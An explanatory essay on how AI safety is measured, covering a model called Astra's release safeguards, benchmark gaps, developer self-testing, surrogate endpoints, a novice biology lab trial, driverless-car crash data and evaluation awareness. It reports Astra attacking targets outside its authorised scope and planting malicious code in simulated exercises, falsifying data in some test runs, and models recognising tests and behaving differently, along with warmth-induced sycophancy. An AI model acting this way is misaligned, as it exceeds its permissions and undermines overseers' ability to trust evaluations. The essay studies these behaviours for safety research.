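The classification determined the conditions of Astra's release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring. A fast program flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model examines them and can block a reply. Specialists with a legitimate need can apply for wider access. In tests of the model without the monitoring, the score for safe replies to the most severe biological requests rose from 0.943 for Sol to 0.998 for Astra. The score for answering harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978, so the stricter training made the model slightly less helpful to ordinary users.

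OpenAI also checked whether Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", which applies to a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human intervention. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four biological design tests, even when OpenAI used versions trained not to refuse. These results offer limited reassurance because OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI is also retiring an earlier test after finding that the name of a setting in the test environment revealed how many correct answers each question had.

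In cybersecurity, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, although the evidence was mixed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser component, but it had recalled at least one flaw from its training data, so OpenAI built a version with flaws disclosed after that data ended. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser without their advice. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

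Successful attacks reasonably count for more than failed ones when the decision concerns safeguards against a severe harm. One success is evidence that the model has the capability, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring it out. OpenAI likewise treats its capability results as a lower bound.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that only a group of testers would at first have access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. A programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend access for defensive work. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a security flaw could be exploited, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue.

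Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A safety score for either company's model is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which form it tested.

### What the tests leave out

A developer can test each property carefully and still overlook an important risk. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues looked for such omissions using the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code accompanies the EU's AI Act and lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that developers should consider when assessing severe, large-scale risks.

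Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find which benchmarks the companies used. The researchers selected five and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tested. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched the experts' most closely. After correction for chance, its agreement with them was 0.75 out of 1 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The model then labelled the full set, and a question could receive several labels.

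The model labelled 104,640 questions as tests of hallucination, which means presenting false or unsupported information as fact, and 56,249 as tests of discriminatory bias. It labelled only 31 as tests of offensive cyber capabilities, 17 as tests of CBRN and five as tests of autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. There were also no questions on collusion or conflict, the two propensities that concern dealings between AI systems.

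The large counts overstate how well the benchmarks cover a risk. More than 88,000 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, where a wrong answer may only show that the model lacks knowledge. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also calculate that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, but nearly all of these are about hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

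Some of the labels may be unreliable. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of hallucination, and the same number as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The second number is hard to believe because the benchmark consists of difficult academic questions.

The small counts understate what developers test. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's biology questions, but the six benchmarks in the study did not include them. General-knowledge exams were also likely to contain few questions about hacking or weapons. The study therefore shows that a developer could not assess these risks with the six benchmarks alone, but it doesn't show that developers ignore the risks.

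Developers have since filled some of these gaps with their own tests. OpenAI tested how well Astra could find faults in AI research experiments and improve the training of small language models. It also tested whether Astra would follow improper instructions on a message board for AI agents, and Astra did not follow them. Some of these tests use OpenAI's own code and hardware, so outsiders can't repeat them. Anyone looking for gaps therefore has to count evaluations by outsiders too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) maps what evaluations by developers and third parties cover.

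### Developers as their own examiners

A developer that designs a test usually also sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether to release the model. It has a commercial interest in the result. Critics object that it can change the standard, report selectively or choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, discusses the change in *Claude Opus 4.8*. The earlier threshold covered a model that could significantly help people trying to develop such weapons. The new one covers a model that could replace scarce, world-leading human experts. Mowshowitz argues that this is strictly harder to reach and so weakens the policy. He also objects that Anthropic calls the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in the policy itself. His first point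 is persuasive if he describes the wording correctly, because a model could help a weapons developer in many ways without replacing a leading virologist. Anthropic could still defend the narrower threshold if expertise is the main obstacle, but it would need evidence for that.

Developers also differ in what they disclose. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had reported. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic described more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus in detail, while DeepSeek reported none for R1. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, and critics cited by Fortune (2025) said this broke the company's public commitments. The AI Agent Index, an MIT project, notes that Google gave no absolute numbers for its tests of whether the model followed usage policies. Such results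 can show that a model improved, but not how often it still fails.

Even a published result can be hard to trace to its evidence. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests that an outside reader should be able to follow a system card from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. The reader may need several documents to do this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the safety policies and the approach to evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Reusing that finding is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5.

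Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can examine a model before anyone else has it, read its reasoning and train versions that do not refuse requests. They also publish results that count against them. OpenAI's tests, for example, led it to place Astra at its highest level of cyber risk, which obliged it to restrict access and pay for extra monitoring.

Outside evaluators can find failures that a developer's own tests miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Astra would stay within its authorised scope during simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some of these attacks, it put malicious code into a simulated open-source project. Explicit limits on internet access reduced the number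 to 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's test with the forbidden target had recorded no such attacks by Astra. Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions.

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had only three days for its tests. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning also referred to being tested in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The benefit of independent testing depends on how much time and access the developer allows.

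It also matters whether the public can find out who did the testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it considerable discretion. In a post on thezvi, Mowshowitz criticised Google for not naming the outside testers of Gemini 3. He pointed out that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts in the company's account.

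Even when outsiders test a model, its developer decides whether to release it. For Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group read an internal report on the safeguards, of which the public has only a summary, and made a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

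## Direct and indirect measures of safety

A direct measure observes the thing people care about, while an indirect measure, or proxy, observes something else that they assume will rise and fall with it. When OpenAI decided how to release Astra, it wanted to prevent an attack with a biological weapon, and it had scores on questions about laboratory work, which are an indirect measure of that harm. The same test can be direct or indirect, depending on what it is used to measure. A virology quiz directly measures what a model knows about virology, but it is a very indirect measure of whether anyone will use the model to start an epidemic.

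### Five measures of one harm

Suppose the harm is that someone with no training makes a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help. The table lists five ways to measure this risk, starting with the most indirect. Each measure after the first removes an assumption that the one above it requires.

| Measure | What evaluators count | Assumption it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Correct answers about laboratory work | None (the starting point) |
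| Refusal rate | Dangerous requests that the model declines | The model will share what it knows with anyone who asks |
| Graded answers | Replies that contain accurate, usable help | Every reply that is not a refusal helps the user |
| Trial with people | Participants who complete the work with and without the model | A novice can act on a good answer, and could not have managed without it |
| Observed harm | Attacks and injuries outside any study | People in the world will attempt what participants did, and nothing else will stop them |

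A knowledge test overstates the danger from a model that knows how to rescue a failed experiment but refuses to explain it. A refusal rate accounts for this but treats all other replies alike, so confident nonsense in reply to a dangerous request counts the same as a correct answer. A crude grader may also count a reply as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even if it then gives the method.

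Grading the content of replies solves that problem. But the graders are often experts, who can fill in a missing step without noticing that a novice would get stuck there. A trial tests whether novices get stuck. It also shows how far people get with only a search engine and videos, which matters because a model adds no risk by repeating what they would have found anyway.

Measuring safety by observed harm requires the fewest assumptions, but the evidence comes too late for the people harmed. It can also be hard to interpret, since a year without attacks may mean that the safeguards work or only that nobody tried to attack.

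A direct measure can be weaker evidence than an indirect one if the study is small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier hands-on laboratory studies of AI help as rare, and says they were short or had ten or fewer participants. A careful indirect test with several hundred graded answers could easily be more informative than a trial of that size.

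### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet before anyone uses it to compare treatments. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. For a surrogate that researchers measure once, the main condition is:

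P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The left side is the probability of the outcome given the surrogate and the treatment, and the right side is the probability given the surrogate alone. They are equal if patients with the same surrogate value have the same chance of the outcome whichever treatment they received. For instance, two otherwise similar patients whose blood pressure settles at the same level would have the same risk of stroke, whichever pill they took. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T).

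The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows what can happen when a surrogate fails this test. After a heart attack, some people have extra, irregular heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. Doctors reasoned that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. The investigators selected patients in whom the drugs did suppress the beats, then randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo.

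According to NEJM Journal Watch's final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 96% of the placebo group and 93% of the drug group were free of cardiac arrest and arrhythmic death after one year. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased the kind of death that doctors had hoped to prevent, so they must have affected survival in some way that the count of irregular beats did not capture.

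In AI testing, Z could be a change to a model, such as extra safety training, while S is the model's test score and T is its rate of harm in use. Prentice's condition would then require two models with the same score to have the same rate of harm, however their developers achieved that score. This is hard to meet, because a developer could train a model to decline requests worded like those in the test, which would improve S without changing T. User approval has a similar weakness as a proxy, since a reply can please someone and still harm them.

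A correlation between scores and harm would not by itself meet the condition. Irregular heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them did not save lives. Researchers also need data on the true outcome to check a surrogate, and a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that affects the body differently. AI developers face the same difficulty with each new model, because a score that tracked harm for the previous model may not track it for the new one.

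Prentice himself calls the criterion "rather restrictive". A proxy that fails it can still be useful evidence, but good results on that proxy can't replace measuring the outcome.

### A laboratory trial with novices

By mid-2025, leading AI models were outperforming experts on tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial to see whether the models' knowledge helped people with little laboratory experience do laboratory work themselves.

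The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a common laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

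The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that can block dangerous replies. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models and five without them completed all three. The table compares these results with two predictions.

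| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed completion | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Both predictions were far too high for both groups, and both were wrong that the group with AI would do about twice as well. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

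The other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The first of the five tasks tested how accurately participants could measure liquids. In the other four, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

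Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large average benefit from mid-2025 models, but it does not show whether the models gave moderate help or none.

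The researchers suggest that knowledge tests may overstate a model's usefulness to novices because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A trial of medical advice from chatbots found a similar gap between the models' medical knowledge and the help users got from them.

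The trial's outcome is still a proxy for an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But a determined person could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks. The average result across 153 volunteers is also weak evidence about the rare person who is unusually skilled or persistent.

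The result also does not measure how much newer models help. The trial ended in August 2025, about a year before OpenAI released Astra, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using the models. Scaling up the estimate of 1.4 in line with newer models' test scores would be unreliable, because one trial cannot establish how laboratory success changes as scores rise. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

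### Disengagements and crashes

Driverless taxis are a deployed AI system whose harms people can count, but early figures on their safety were indirect. From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous cars to report disengagements, which are times when the system switches off because it detects a failure, or when a test driver has to take control for safety.

The number of disengagements depends on how readily drivers take over and which roads a company chooses. A company that tells its drivers to intervene at the slightest doubt may report more disengagements than a reckless competitor. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The department also did not require the reports for cars operating under a deployment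 permit, so they did not cover full commercial service.

In April 2026, California adopted rules that ended disengagement reports. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must instead report total miles, system failures, hard braking during testing, and occasions when a driverless car gets stuck in traffic. Companies with any type of permit must also report crashes. Hard braking is still a proxy for danger, but because companies also report miles and crashes, researchers can investigate whether companies whose cars brake hard more often also have more crashes.

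Crash rates per mile are a much more direct measure. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

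Waymo publishes newer figures on its website. Over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes an earlier version of these figures as peer-reviewed, but Waymo claims peer review only for the methods.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a broadly similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

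Even this comparison required many judgements. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, while driverless car companies had to report minor scrapes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, then read the reports and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met this standard, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car operating without a driver. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish how many miles their cars drive.

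The measured improvement also depends on which crashes are counted. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The figures cover different years and types of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where in the city its cars drive most. A general claim that the cars are "90% safer" would leave out these differences.

### Safer than whom?

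Critics also dispute which human drivers Waymo uses for comparison. TechSpot, a technology news site, points out that the human average includes people who are distracted, tired or impaired. A car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo defends the comparison because it is meant to show how the company's cars change current road safety, and the drivers now on the road include such people. In other research, on avoiding collisions, the company has compared its cars with an attentive, unimpaired driver. It has not calculated a crash rate for attentive, unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

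Vehicle age could matter too, since newer cars have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference, at least for insurance claims.

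Streetsblog USA (2026) argues for public transport as another alternative, citing a transport researcher's estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. A city should consider that comparison when deciding how to spend its transport budget. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would learn most from the crash rate of professional drivers, but Waymo has found no public data good enough to calculate it across a wide range of crash outcomes.

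The likelihood that a crash injures someone also depends on how many people are in the car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint, Jang (2026) found that 52.1% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger aboard. Someone was injured in 28.1% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and in 65.6% of the human ones. Among driverless crashes with a passenger, the share was 43.8%. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, but this estimate relies on only 80 crashes with passengers, and those trips may have differed in other ways.

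An empty car has no passengers to injure in a crash, which is a benefit but not evidence of better driving. Pedestrian injuries are a better measure of driving because they do not depend on whether the car has a passenger. Waymo reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving injury or property damage fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million autonomous miles between 2024 and 2025. Miles rose by a factor of about 3.3, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. Some of the fall in the rate may be due to a 2025 rule change that reduced reporting of minor damage, and the 2025 mileage is extrapolated.

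Crash figures leave out other harms. San Francisco officials complained in 2023 that stalled autonomous cars were blocking traffic, sometimes for hours. California's motor vehicle department knew of such incidents only from social media and news reports, which is one reason the new rules require companies to report them.

### Harms too severe to wait for

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a driverless car before it has a long crash record. For cars of ordinary weight, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires at least 50,000 test miles in each phase before deployment. Companies must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

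Waymo estimates that human drivers in its areas have 0.21 serious injury crashes per million miles, so a car as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 1% chance of such a crash in 50,000 miles. Test mileage alone cannot show that a car rarely has serious injury crashes, so the decision to release it depends on indirect evidence. Waymo likewise uses its safety case to decide whether a car is safe enough to release, and crash data to check that decision afterwards.

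Nobody can responsibly plan to check a judgement about engineered epidemics this way, because one mistake could kill a great many people. Supporters of acting on indirect measures argue that a developer should restrict a model if the developer cannot rule out that the model would give serious help with a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic followed this reasoning when they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Speed is another argument for relying on tests. A developer can run a set of questions before release, while Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, when newer models were already available.

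Sceptics can point to CAST, in which a plausible theory and an improving proxy led doctors to give patients drugs that killed some of them. Restrictions on AI models can also do harm, because they can block legitimate research as well as misuse. They are hard to prove unnecessary, because if no attack happens, supporters can credit the safeguards and critics can conclude that there was never much danger. Sceptics can also cite the predictions for the laboratory trial, in which informed people greatly overestimated how much AI would help.

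CAST supports running trials more strongly than it supports ignoring proxies. Its investigators could count deaths among heart patients and stop the drugs, but researchers cannot ethically run an equivalent trial with an epidemic as the outcome. They can still replace some of the assumptions with evidence, as Hong and colleagues did by having novices work with a common laboratory virus. Until such evidence exists for current models, precautions that a developer can later relax are easier to justify than permanent ones.

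Low scores on knowledge tests can be stronger evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. If testers have brought out everything a model knows, a low score means that it lacks the necessary knowledge and so cannot pass it on. A model that has the knowledge may still be of little use to a novice. Astra exceeded at least two of OpenAI's four thresholds for laboratory knowledge, so these tests could not rule out that it could provide serious help. Trials with people would be the next most direct source of evidence.

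## Why test results differ from behaviour in use

Trials with people can show why a model that passes a test may be less useful or less safe once the public uses it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind on medical advice. It is separate from the review of 445 benchmarks, which Andrew Bean also led.

### What users tell the model and what they take from it

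Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In 2024 the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice.

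When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

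| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model names one while talking to a participant | Relevant conditions in a participant's final answer (average, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out facts the model needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message gave only part of the necessary information in 16 of them. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

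More of the loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

Two common kinds of test did not predict these failures. The first used 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the matching scenario right. The second used GPT-4o to play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that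 of real participants, and their success at choosing the level of care was only weakly related. Simulated users are cheap and common in AI testing, so this result matters beyond medicine.

The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully or panic. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The comparison within the trial is more informative because the models and scenarios stayed the same. Performance fell sharply when a person had to consult the model.

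### A change of tone

Developers can also change a model in ways that their usual benchmarks fail to detect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They then tested the original and warm versions on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

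Errors rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points on plain questions, less than the 10 to 30 points that Bengio and colleagues cite. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." People who turn to a chatbot for comfort are often sad and sometimes hold false beliefs, so a test made of plain questions would underestimate the increase in errors for them.

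To check whether the extra training alone had damaged the models, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm replies were also shorter, but errors still rose by 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

The warm models scored about the same as the originals on tests of broad knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench), except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these three tests could easily conclude that the training had changed only the model's style. But the warm models' error rate was 8.6 points higher on MedQA, which is also a standard benchmark, so a different choice of benchmarks would have revealed the problem.

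### Long conversations and missing context

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. The statement is credible because it is against the company's interest, but it includes no failure rates. Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks use single-exchange tests, which cannot detect failures that emerge over a long conversation.

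OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training the model to connect a request with earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. The company also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52% respectively.

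These figures are hard to use because OpenAI does not give the rates before and after the changes. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, with the model still failing in 70% of cases, or a rise from 60% to 90%, with it failing in only 10%.

A test can also leave out who the user is. Advice to skip meals to lose weight may do little harm to most adults but seriously harm someone with diabetes. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. A language model graded the safety of each reply on a seven-point scale, both with and without a client's profile.

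When the grader had no client profile, the replies scored about 5 ("safe"). The same replies scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the grader knew the client was highly vulnerable, and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability.

To test whether users could solve this problem by mentioning their circumstances, the researchers added up to five personal facts to each question and collected new replies. The scores for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. The results were similar whether the researchers chose the facts that users said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant, because the two lists were nearly the same.

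This study's weak point is its grader, which the researchers did not check against expert judgement. A language model that has just read about someone's debts and chronic illness may mark down almost any advice. Vulnerable people plausibly face more risk than a generic test suggests, but the two-point difference is only a rough indication of how much more.

Context can mislead a model as well as inform it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on diagnostic cases with a neutral prompt, a misleading cue or an authoritative cue. Compared with the neutral prompt, the misleading cue lowered the four models' accuracy by 8.0 to 14.5 percentage points and the authoritative cue by 19.0 to 32.5. Gemini's accuracy, for example, fell from 65.0% with the neutral prompt to 53.0% with the misleading cue and 32.5% with the authoritative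 one. A neutral test would therefore overstate how well these models do when a user confidently suggests a wrong diagnosis.

### The rest of the product

Users meet a model as part of a product, and the product can change the model's behaviour. For example, a company can add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three of their original models to be warm. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training, but when users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. A friendly assistant built on a tested model may therefore be less accurate than the model was in the developer's tests.

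ChatGPT and Claude can also carry information from one conversation to the next, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Kempermann and colleagues did not test the effect of this memory, and a benchmark that starts each question in a fresh conversation can't test it. OpenAI's safety summaries show that stored context can make a model more careful, but the company's graders gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

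When a model can use tools, small differences in its instructions can have large effects on its behaviour. In AISI's exercises, instructions that explicitly limited internet access nearly eliminated Astra's attacks on outside targets. Behaviour in use therefore depends partly on how carefully customers write their instructions.

Developers also keep changing products after testing them, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update and its safety update of May 2026. A score applies to the version the developer tested, and people may be using a different one a month later.

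### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate its safety in use.

One way researchers measure evaluation awareness is to show a model transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. The usual score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best models in a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues scored 0.71 to 0.77 on ordinary chats, compared with 0.81 for people.

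Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *SayDo* (2026), which tests model safety in chat and in control of a simulated robot, examined dangerous tasks with visible reasoning. The models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of cases when they gave a single reply, and in 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Developers of closed models often release only summaries of the reasoning, and *Value Leakage* (2026) warns that these may omit remarks about being tested.

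A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it examined, so a search of their reasoning would have detected very little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one way to study silent awareness, using a model that adds a particular kind of note to its code when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers look for replies that contain the note but don't mention a test.

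The third method is to train a simple program, called a probe, to detect a model's awareness of being tested from its internal activity. Probes do not depend on what the model writes, but they can pick up the wrong signal. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

### Several abilities under one name

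*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of measure of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, in 37 open models. On chat transcripts, 24 of the models did better than chance at telling tests from real use, and the best scored 0.714. The researchers then used prompts that separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance. Much of the apparent awareness was recognition of exam-style formatting.

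In another test, rewording the questions badly disrupted some models' answers about whether they were being tested, but an internal probe could still distinguish test prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. A model may therefore have information about its situation that its answers do not reveal.

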